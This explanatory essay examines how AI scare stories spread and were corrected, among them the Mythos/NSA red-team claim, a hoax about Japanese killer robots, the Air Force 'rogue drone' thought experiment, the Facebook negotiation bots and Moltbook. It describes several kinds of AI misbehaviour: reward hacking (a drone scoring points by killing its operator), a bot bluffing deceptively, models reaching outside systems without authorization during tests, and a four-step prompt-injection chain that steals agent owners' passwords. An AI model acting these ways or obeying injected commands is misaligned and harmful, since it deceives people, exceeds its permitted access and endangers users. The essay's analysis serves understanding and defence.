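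On June 11, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, brought up Mythos at a Banking Committee hearing. He said that "this tool" had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that AI companies should be required to have their most advanced models tested before release.

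The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), published on June 14, is about new restrictions on Anthropic's models. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defense editor, quoted Warner's remark accurately and made clear that the senator was passing on what Rudd had told him. The quotation takes up one sentence in a comparison between AI and encryption, and the surrounding text doesn't mention a test.

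The quotation drew little attention for about a week, then spread across social media over the weekend of June 20. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post, records that some people shared it as "BREAKING: NSA confirms" a breach, though the NSA had confirmed nothing. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* pointed out that nobody had disclosed which systems the claim referred to. The word "our" was also ambiguous. If Rudd said it, it would probably have meant the systems he ran, but if a senator said it, it could have meant the whole government's. Most people chose the more dramatic reading, that it meant the NSA's.

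News sites made mistakes of their own:

- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped "almost" from the headline but kept it in the text.
- Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* stated the break-in as fact and moved Warner's remark to a hearing of the Intelligence Committee, where it would have carried more weight.
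- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* dated the test to June 11, which was the day of the hearing.
- Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, identified the model as Mythos 5, the newest version.
- TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* identified it as the earlier Mythos Preview. It also announced that the government had "confirmed" the danger and that Warner had "testified", as if he had been a witness.

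None of these errors is large, but a reader who saw several of them together would believe that a witness had told the Intelligence Committee that an AI had broken into everything the NSA had, and that the government had confirmed it.

### What the corrections established

On June 21, Joshi responded on X that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". He said he had included the line to convey how powerful the model was, but "it was a mistake not to have added caveats". According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), Joshi also reported that an American official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The work was a red-team test, an authorized attack on an organization's own systems to find their weaknesses.

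Two days later, the Associated Press published *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours during a joint exercise. That did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (Wright, 2026) summarized a *New York Times* report from the same day, in which officials went further and said that Mythos had not exploited the flaws at all. They also said the test environment was so tightly controlled that a foreign spy agency was very unlikely to reproduce it.

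A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a bad lock on a door, and exploiting it means using it to get in. An attacker may find a vulnerability but fail to exploit it because another defense blocks them or because the flaw is only useful to someone already inside. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so an outside attacker would first have to reach the network.

These corrections are probably right, but in one way they are less well sourced than the claim they correct. Warner spoke publicly under his own name and named the general who had told him. The corrections came from anonymous officials, and Joshi's source could be the same person as the Associated Press's. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, was one of the few to tell readers that the Associated Press's account depended on a single official.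 Officials had a reason to play down the result, and Warner had a reason to play it up. Both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The anonymous account is still more believable. It is more specific, it describes what such tests normally involve, and Joshi had nothing to gain by weakening his own article. It remains unclear how far the model got. "Broke into almost all" and "found flaws but used none" can't both be accurate, and the official who spoke to the Associated Press did not rule out something in between.

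People distorted the corrections as well. Joshi wrote that the result "surely" depended on other tools and particular conditions. Tom's Hardware turned this inference into a report that testers had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools" in a simulated setting. Virtual Uncle thought the test had probably used replicas of the networks, which the official in the Associated Press's report did not say. In Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said she expected the correction to reach fewer people than the claim. She based this on experience and had not measured this case.

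Even Warner's version did not describe an escape, because the testers had aimed the model at those systems. Someone who reads only that an AI hacked the NSA has no reason to think people were directing it.

### What remained alarming

A tool that finds weaknesses in some of the government's most sensitive systems within hours is worrying even if it doesn't exploit them, because a person can. There is also evidence that Mythos can exploit flaws itself. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin involving California's emergency services office, reports that the model discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

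Users outside the government had similar experiences. TechRadar reported that Mozilla used Mythos to help fix more than 400 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, and considered Mythos as capable as the world's best security researchers. Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly two months. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

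More than a hundred security experts told the administration in a letter that the company's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good". That is an argument against restricting one company's products, but it is not reassuring, since it means that other models can do much of the same work. On June 22 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could sharply change the threat of cyberattacks within months.

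A real escape came to light soon afterwards. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The cause was mundane, as a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Still, the incident was much closer to what people had imagined in June.

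### The order came first

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version with more safeguards, which the company had just released to the public. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Straight Arrow noted that the government had previously used such controls on AI hardware but never on a model. The government gave little public explanation for the order.

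Several writers used the NSA story to explain the restrictions, though the dates make part of that explanation impossible. The full headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) adds "that would explain the ban". Tom's Hardware wrote that Rudd's words appeared to supply "the missing context", and Chomsky presented the restrictions as a response to the test.

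| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government vetting of new AI models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Warner repeats Rudd's remark at a Senate hearing |
| June 12 | The administration restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 14 | The Economist prints the remark |
| June 20 and 21 | The claim goes viral, and Joshi adds his caveats |
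| June 23 | An official describes the test to the Associated Press |

The viral claim can't have caused the order, because it came eight days later. The article in The Economist can't have caused it either, because the article was about the order. Warner's remark came one day before the order, but the order would have been a very fast response to one sentence at a banking hearing.

The test itself is harder to rule out as the reason for the ban, because it took place before Warner spoke and the administration could have learned the result directly from the NSA. Officials might well want to keep foreigners from using a model that had just found holes in classified systems. But the available evidence suggests a different reason. Anthropic said that the government's letter named no specific concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the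 safeguards on Fable 5. Ingram summarizes a post in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that this kind of bypass was less dangerous than a broader one and did not justify a ban. Tom's Hardware conflated the two matters, writing as if the jailbreak were Anthropic's explanation of the NSA break-in.

Anthropic has an interest in describing the problem as minor, and the government has not published its side. According to Joshi's official, the order cut off the NSA's own red teams from Mythos, which had just exposed weaknesses in their systems. That is odd if the test prompted the order, though it could have been an oversight by people in a hurry. The Economist thought the administration might have wanted to punish the company.

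The viral story did not produce the order, and nobody has shown that the test did, but the story made the unexplained order seem justified. It also became attached to a remedy that Warner had not been asking for. He wanted mandatory testing, and five days after the hearing, *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) showed him pressing the head of the federal civilian cybersecurity agency about the loss of nearly a third of its staff. Neither testing nor staffing has much to do with the nationality of Anthropic's customers.

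Members of the public drew other conclusions. Tom's Hardware looked at a Reddit forum for users of Anthropic's models and found that most commenters blamed the government for poor security. Many others suspected exaggeration or a marketing stunt, and a smaller group thought the skeptics were underestimating AI. This is one reporter's impression of one forum, but hardly any of the commenters could have said what the model had done.

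### Why secrecy favors such stories

The NSA seldom confirms or denies reports about its operations, because if it denied only the false ones, its silence would confirm the true ones. A "no comment" is therefore no evidence either way, but people tend to hear it as a yes, as the man with the grinning classmate did. A denial might not have helped much, since anyone who believes in a secret operation expects the agency to deny it. One participant in Packer's discussion disbelieved the printer virus story and concluded that the military had invented it to conceal its real methods of electronic warfare.

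A second difficulty is that readers can't question unnamed officials. A few questions would have sorted out the printer story, such as whether the officials had seen the chip or only been told about it, and whether they first heard of it before or after April 1991. Unlike Duffy, his readers had no way to ask. In 2026, the useful question was whether Mythos had entered any system or only listed its flaws, and Rudd could have answered it in a sentence. Instead, the public got a senator's memory of a private conversation, then anonymous officials' corrections of that memory.

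True information about the NSA also reaches the public through anonymous reports, so ignoring them altogether is not a good solution. The agency's use of Mythos is one example. Another may be a *Financial Times* report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Garfinkel faced this problem in 1995. Many computer scientists suspected the NSA of designing weak security standards for civilians so it could get around them, and he concluded that there was no way to tell because the agency designed the standards in secret. He supported a law that left such standards to a civilian agency working in the open.

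Public test reports would do something similar for claims about AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and people could have compared Warner's sentence with a report from it. But The Economist noted that the administration had recently told the center to stop publishing its reports, perhaps temporarily.

Officials can sometimes say more without revealing anything sensitive. On November 17, 2026, a system that NSA employees use to share classified information went down. That evening, ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had seen no sign of an attack. Later that week, Clayton linked the outage to work on fixing flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites. He could be wrong,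 but because he is named, reporters can question him about it. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) still relied on unnamed people for the news that the network was running again.

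## The robots in Japan and the Air Force drone

The story that four military robots killed 29 people in a Japanese laboratory depends, like the printer virus story, on an unnamed intelligence insider, but here the only person who claims to have spoken to him is a UFO researcher. Five years after she first told the story in public, an Air Force colonel said that a drone had killed its operator in a simulation. There is no evidence that either event happened, but the drone story illustrates a real way that AI systems fail.

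### Twenty-nine dead in an unnamed laboratory

Linda Moulton Howe, who writes and lectures about aliens, told the robot story on February 10, 2018, at the Conscious Life Expo in Los Angeles. According to Know Your Meme's *Linda Moulton Howe's Robot Uprising Conspiracy Theory*, the title of her talk was a question about whether AI was an existential threat to human civilization. The fact-checking site Snopes transcribed the passage. Howe said that a former Marine who did contract work for the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had phoned her on August 26, 2017. He told her that four robots built for military use at "a top robotics company in Japan" had shot 29 people in the lab with "metal bullets" that week. He said workers switched off two of the robots and dismantled a third, but the last one started repairing itself and used a satellite link to get instructions for making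 itself stronger than it had been.

Howe never named the insider, so nobody can question him. In another telling, she said his phone was tapped, so he could only send short texts or call for 30 seconds. She also said he hadn't seen the killings and had only come across the information in his work, so her audience got the story third-hand at best.

She didn't name the company, the town or any of the dead either. The figure of 29 sounds as if it came from a report, but readers can't check it without a name to look up. Snopes pointed out that if dozens of Japan's top scientists had died or disappeared, it should have made the news even if someone had hidden the robots' part in it.

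The story also includes an explanation for the lack of evidence. The caller supposedly told Howe that she would never hear about the killings in the news, because the company had too much to lose and the government wanted robot soldiers. If a believer searches for reports and finds none, that fits what the caller predicted.

These features make the story easy to retell and hard to disprove, but they leave nothing to learn from it. In an interview quoted in Katzowitz's *Conspiracy theory involving robots killing scientists goes viral*, Howe said of the robots' makers, "They don't know why, but the four rebelled or acted autonomously". An engineer who believed the story would not know what to fix. Even the satellite doesn't explain much, since it could send instructions to a damaged robot but couldn't supply the parts needed to repair it.

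### "This week", for five years

Truth or Fiction, another fact-checking site, traced most versions to a video posted in April 2018. Less than two weeks earlier, *The Guardian* had reported that AI researchers from nearly 30 countries were boycotting a South Korean university over a new weapons laboratory. Howe had given her talk two months before, so the boycott did not inspire the story. It may have brought the video more viewers, and it could explain why some later versions are set in South Korea.

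For eight months people shared the story in clips and screenshots. On December 15 a Facebook user posted an apparent screenshot of a news article that seems never to have existed. Three days later the satire site Huzlers published an article in which the surviving witness was "Dexter who runs the laboratory", the hero of a children's cartoon. The printer virus story began as a joke and was later reported as news, but this story was already spreading when the satire appeared. That week a tweet of Howe's video drew more than 5.6 million views and 110,000 retweets, and Katzowitz found that three of Google's first five suggestions for "robot" related to her speech. He also found that most commenters didn't believe her, so the number of views is a poor measure of belief.

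The story reappeared on August 28, 2022, in an Instagram post examined by Malashenko (2022) in *Fact Check*. Howe says "this week" in the recording, so the massacre sounds recent each time someone reposts it. Other people had already dated it to January 17, 2021. The Instagram post combined Howe's voice with film of a Russian robot firing guns and an American one doing forward rolls, and it ended with Elon Musk's 2018 warning that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

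Some retellings changed the plot. The Austrian fact-checking group Mimikama found one in which the rebuilt robot repairs its three companions and all four then kill the scientists. This is a better story than Howe's, because the satellite link now leads to the massacre. A Facebook version from March 2023 added a motive, with footage of people taunting robots until the robots fight back. Czopek (2023), in *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody*, identified the footage as clips from comedy films.

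People who debunked the story made mistakes as well. Funnell (2022), in *Murderous AI Robots' Lab Rampage Conspiracy Theory Has Been Dredged Up Again*, dated Howe's talk to February 2017, six months before the phone call described in the talk. The alleged event has no identified location or victims, so it is hard to deny firmly. Reuters' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists in Japan* (2023) could report only that its journalists had found no sign of it in Japan or South Korea. Japan's industry ministry told the agency that, to its knowledge, the story had no basis in fact.

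Some deaths caused by machines are well documented. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) describes how a malfunctioning robot killed Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in 1981 when he got in its path. It also counts 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. The essay quotes a book that gives even Urada's robot a motive, saying it worked out "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat".

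*The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report about an autonomous Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, only a small computer running software trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Russian troops had sent it to attack a gas station, so it was carrying out its assigned attack rather than rebelling.

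### What the colonel said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* covered his talk in three paragraphs under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Hamilton described a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and said, "We were training it in simulation." The drone got points for destroying sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

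Hamilton was arguing that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics. But he, Robinson and Bridgewater attributed thoughts and a motive to the drone before any newspaper picked up the story. Hamilton said that the system "started realising" its problem, and Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that it "decided" the operator was interfering with its "higher mission".

According to *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx, the summary appeared on May 26 and attracted little notice until May 31, when people began posting screenshots of it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet that told the story in five short sentences. They mention the drone, the operators and the towers, but not the points, which explained why the drone attacked. They also leave out the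 simulation, although the attached screenshot mentioned it.

The timing helped the drone story spread. Navy Times (2023) noted that technology executives had warned in an open letter only days earlier that AI could wipe out humanity. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the think tank Center for a New American Security, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that a year earlier the story might have interested only a few niche communities.

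### The correction

Vice logged three changes to its article within 11 hours. At 8:37 p.m. on June 1, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no human had died. At 12:55 a.m., they changed the headline and text because the Air Force had denied running the simulation. At 7:30 a.m., they changed both again because Hamilton had told the Royal Aeronautical Society that he "misspoke". He said the scenario was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, "real or simulated".

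The Air Force's spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, instead said that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context". This is unconvincing, because "We were training it in simulation" means much the same in any context. Hamilton's own explanation fits his words better. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* suggested that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out where the thought experiment came from. But Hamilton was the only source for the claim, so no evidence for it remained after he withdrew it.

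Unlike Howe's Marine, Hamilton could explain himself, and he did so within two days of the story going viral, but the correction spread unevenly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, told DefenseScoop that several retractions came out very quickly but "the damage was done". Sandboxx judged that most people had ignored the correction, though it gave no figures. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) examined an Instagram video that claimed the drone "had a mind of its own". The video was from June 2, the day of Hamilton's statement.

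In May 2026, TweakTown's article was still titled *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, although its text includes the Air Force's denial. The opening of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* also describes the drone's attack as something that happened in a test.

### A scoring rule with a hole in it

Hamilton's scenario involves reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn more points. Suppose a simulated drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. It may fire unless the operator says no, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone destroys seven sites and scores 70 if it obeys, but it destroys all ten and scores 100 if it kills the operator first, because no one is left to forbid a strike.

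The table compares this rule with two attempts to repair it.

| What the drone does | 10 points per site destroyed | Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 10 points only for sites the operator approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the 50-point penalty, killing the operator scores less than obeying, but the designers set no penalty for destroying the communication tower. They could add one, but a drone that flew behind a hill, out of radio contact, would still score 100. Awarding points only for approved sites is a better fix, because a drone that loses contact with the operator scores nothing. However, the drone could still raise its score by reporting harmless buildings as missile sites and getting more of them approved.

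For a drone to learn to kill its operator in a simulation, the simulation must let it hit the operator, and it must do so in enough practice runs for the higher score to affect its behavior. It does not have to resent the operator or know what an operator is. It must also be able to fire without approval, since killing the operator would otherwise gain it nothing. The War Zone asked how the drone had got around the human's approval, and why the designers had relied on deducting points when they could have blocked attacks on friendly forces altogether. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone ran the test as Hamilton described it.

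This general kind of failure does happen, however. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls it reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that departs from the intended goal. Its hypothetical example is a weapon that has to reduce the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone and starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. Scharre gave DefenseScoop a real example, a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. He said such surprises usually come from a system taking its directions literally or finding a flaw in its reward, and rarely from one that understands its situation and turns on its controller.

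*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that instructions and rewards may leave out consequences that matter once a system acts, and that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available. The paused Tetris game harmed nobody, but a drone with the same kind of flaw in its scoring could kill someone if it had live weapons and nothing else to stop it.

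### Did the debunking bury the idea?

The case for worrying about reward hacking was as strong after Hamilton withdrew his story as it had been before he told it, because it rested on examples like the Tetris program. But Hamilton went too far when he said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. A thought experiment can show that a rule has a loophole, but tests are needed to show how often a system finds it and whether other safeguards work.

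Some people dismissed the idea along with the event. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* suggested that Hamilton might have watched *The Terminator* too often, and said that the program in his story "randomly went rogue", although he had given a reason for its behavior. The article never explained the scoring problem. Although it was debunking the story, it also speculated that the test had taken place and the government was hiding it, a cover-up like the one in Howe's story. It admitted that there was no evidence for this.

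Shanahan thought that the events could not have happened as Hamilton described, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". He may well be right about that drone, but reviewers might still miss a less obvious flaw. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed people thinking about safety early, but someone having imagined a failure is not much reason for confidence.

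Other specialists thought the scenario was worth considering even though it had not happened. Scharre called it "a good thought experiment because sometimes systems do surprising things". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such scenarios, and said every organization working on AI should do the same. Even after its last correction, Vice compared the scenario to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that follows its one instruction, to make paperclips, even when doing so harms everyone else. These views come from a few experts and journalists, so they are little evidence of what the wider public concluded.

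Many people probably never encountered the idea that an AI system might pursue a score in a way its designers did not want. The viral tweet left out the drone's points, and the Instagram video attributed its behavior to a mind instead. Someone who believed those versions and later learned that the test was invented could stop believing in a rebellion without ever having heard about the scoring problem. A real case of the problem was described in a similar way in 2026, after OpenAI models broke into outside systems to obtain test answers. Rebecca Gordon's commentary *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) discussed the break-in alongside fears about armed drones and described it as an attack that the models had carried out "of their own volition".

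## Chatbots said to have a secret language

Hamilton's drone was imaginary, but in 2017 two real Facebook programs behaved oddly because of how researchers had scored them. The researchers rewarded the programs for good deals and gave them no points for readable English, and the messages between them turned into repetitive nonsense. Seven weeks after Facebook described the work, newspapers were reporting that it had shut down machines that had invented their own language. Similar headlines greeted Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in early 2026. (An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf.)

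### Bargaining over hats

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built programs that exchanged messages to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each program had private point values for the objects, and the full set was always worth 10 points to each. After negotiating, the two programs separately recorded the deal, and both scored zero if their records differed.

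The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then one practiced against another, and reinforcement learning adjusted it according to the points it won. Every word it had used became more likely in future if the deal beat the running average, and less likely if the deal fell short, with the largest changes to words near the end of the negotiation. The calculation did not depend on whether the words were English.

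A program can't drift far from English if its partner still responds like a person. But when the researchers let both programs change at once, both could pick up an odd phrase that happened to come before a good deal. One message began "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something. To prevent this drift, the researchers kept the partner fixed and added a round of practice at imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

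It is hard to say whether the nonsense was a language. A Facebook spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that such conversations sometimes ended in a deal, so the messages may have carried some information. But the bots could also have reached agreement through a fixed habit of dividing the objects in one way. Journalists disagreed about what the messages meant. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) interpreted a row of "i"s as a number of objects, while Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange". In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a linguist accepted the word "language" in the loose sense that covers machine code, and bet that the bots' system would have no descendants in ten years.

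The paper's more worrying result was that a bot bluffed in clear English. In a negotiation with a person, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. The bot asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books as if this were a concession, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the person scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and most of the people who negotiated with the bots did not realize they were dealing with a machine.

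### How a change of settings became an emergency

The phrase in the headlines came from a Facebook blog post of June 14, 2017, which said the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Lewis and colleagues had written only of "divergence from human language". By June 16, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) had quoted an article in *The Atlantic* that treated this as a glimpse of the future of language. Four days later *The Atlantic* printed a long sample of the messages, and readers of Language Log mostly joked about it.

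The shutdown became part of the story in July. On July 14, Co.Design, a technology site, published a fairly calm article explaining that the chatbots had not been rewarded for using English. But it also said that researchers had noticed the new language, and added, "Then they stopped it." Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated that line, which could mean that the researchers changed a setting or that they cut the power.

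The next day Elon Musk told American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such talk irresponsible, and the bots were used to illustrate their quarrel. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced part of how the story spread. On July 29 Inquisitr combined Co.Design's sample of the messages with a reference to Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets copied IANS. IANS also reported that the experiment took place a few days after the quarrel, although Facebook had published it in June.

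Retellings added claims that the bots had disobeyed and that the engineers were afraid. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* described the bots as "defying codes provided". Another site said that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), an Australian television program called the affair an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Independent's headline said the robots had "shut down", but the article explained in parentheses that the researchers had not been afraid.

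On July 31 Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers had for decades been publishing work on AI agents that invent languages. Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. He said that, by the newspapers' standard, researchers shut down AI every time they stop a job on a machine.

Lewis confirmed that his team had stopped the runs in which the bots drifted from English. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably meant briefly shutting them down. The newspapers were therefore close to right about what the researchers did but wrong about why. This looks like what Allport and Postman called assimilation, since *The Terminator* had given its viewers a reason to switch off a computer that is talking to another one. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher,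 told The Register that corporate laboratories shared the blame because they promoted their results so aggressively, and Facebook's own blog post supports his claim.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use its owner's files and messaging apps. The owner describes the agent's personality in a text file, and the agent then visits the site every few hours.

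Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents proposing encrypted channels that humans could not read, or a language of their own. Musk described this as "the very early stages of the singularity", a point at which AI advances beyond human control. The *New York Post* wrote in a headline that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall".

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots about private communication. In a post quoted by Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, he reported that two traced back to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Reason (2026) adds that the bot proposing a new language belonged to a man with an app for messages between AIs. Stewart had no obvious reason to play the posts down, because his employer is a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI.

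It is less clear how much of the whole site people wrote. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a security company, found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI at all. A *Wired* reporter easily posed as a bot, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, but an owner who tells it to post will make those intervals less regular. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Accounts with a result below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 percent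 of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

These percentages are rough. An agent may post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing, and one that posts on schedule may be acting out a personality its owner wrote. Li's main check was a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, which fits the theory that people were running them. But elsewhere Li contradicts this, writing that the scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no reconnecting.

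Li traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The secret language theme was the hardest to attribute to people. Its share of posts fell only from 0.75 to 0.48 percent after the outage, while the share of anti-human manifestos fell sevenfold. Some agents may well have posted about secret languages unprompted.

Even so, the agents were in a poor position to conspire because they rarely answered one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million Moltbook posts and found that agents returned 3.3 percent of interactions, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. The agents' boasts did not hold up either. One bot claimed that it had found a method of disabling human brains with sound in a declassified CIA document and had already infected 6.7 billion devices. The document exists, but it is a report on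 meditation, according to Blaze Media's *AI bot says it figured out how to kill all of mankind* (2026).

### "An echo of an echo of an echo"

Batra, who by 2026 ran a company that makes AI agents, told Kahn he felt he was watching the "same movie" again. He said people kept seeing intentions in things that had ordinary mechanical explanations, which he thought revealed more about people than about the bots.

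Kahn argues that the two cases had different causes. The Facebook bots drifted from English because their training rewarded only the deals they reached. The models behind Moltbook's agents were no longer being trained, so success on the site could not have changed them in the same way. They produced likely text for a forum full of bots, based on the vast amount of human writing they had learned from. That writing includes science fiction about rebellious machines and many Reddit posts asking to continue a conversation in private. Batra thought it also included the coverage of his own experiment, which he called "an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, the false reports of 2017 helped to produce the posts that alarmed people in 2026. This is plausible, but neither he nor Kahn offers a test of it.

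Kahn also concedes that imitation may be harmful. An agent with access to its owner's computer can do damage by copying a scheming character from fiction, even if it has no aims of its own.

### The private messages anyone could read

Moltbook did have private messages between agents, and for a time anyone on the internet could read them. The founder had boasted that AI wrote all of the site's code. On January 31 Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what its holder can see, but Moltbook's database did not. The key gave access to about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and every agent's login tokens. Some of the conversations contained passwords for other companies' services. Moltbook fixed the flaws a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

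Outsiders could also edit any post, which was more dangerous than reading the messages. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web pages it visits as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, which means planting a command in something the agent will read:

1. The attacker puts the command in a Moltbook post, for example an instruction to install a new tool.
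2. An agent reads the post on its regular visit and treats the command as part of its job.
3. The agent runs the tool on its owner's computer, where it has access to files and accounts.
4. The tool sends the owner's passwords to the attacker.

Wiz changed a post to prove that the first step was possible and did not report that anyone had carried out the rest. But many people were trying similar things without breaking into the database. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found that 3,378, or 1.48 percent, were plainly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands. The company also classified 18 percent of posts as harmful, but this figure is weaker because it consists mostly of "manipulative" rhetoric, a category that 10a Labs admits may be too broad. The company did not measure how many attempts succeeded.

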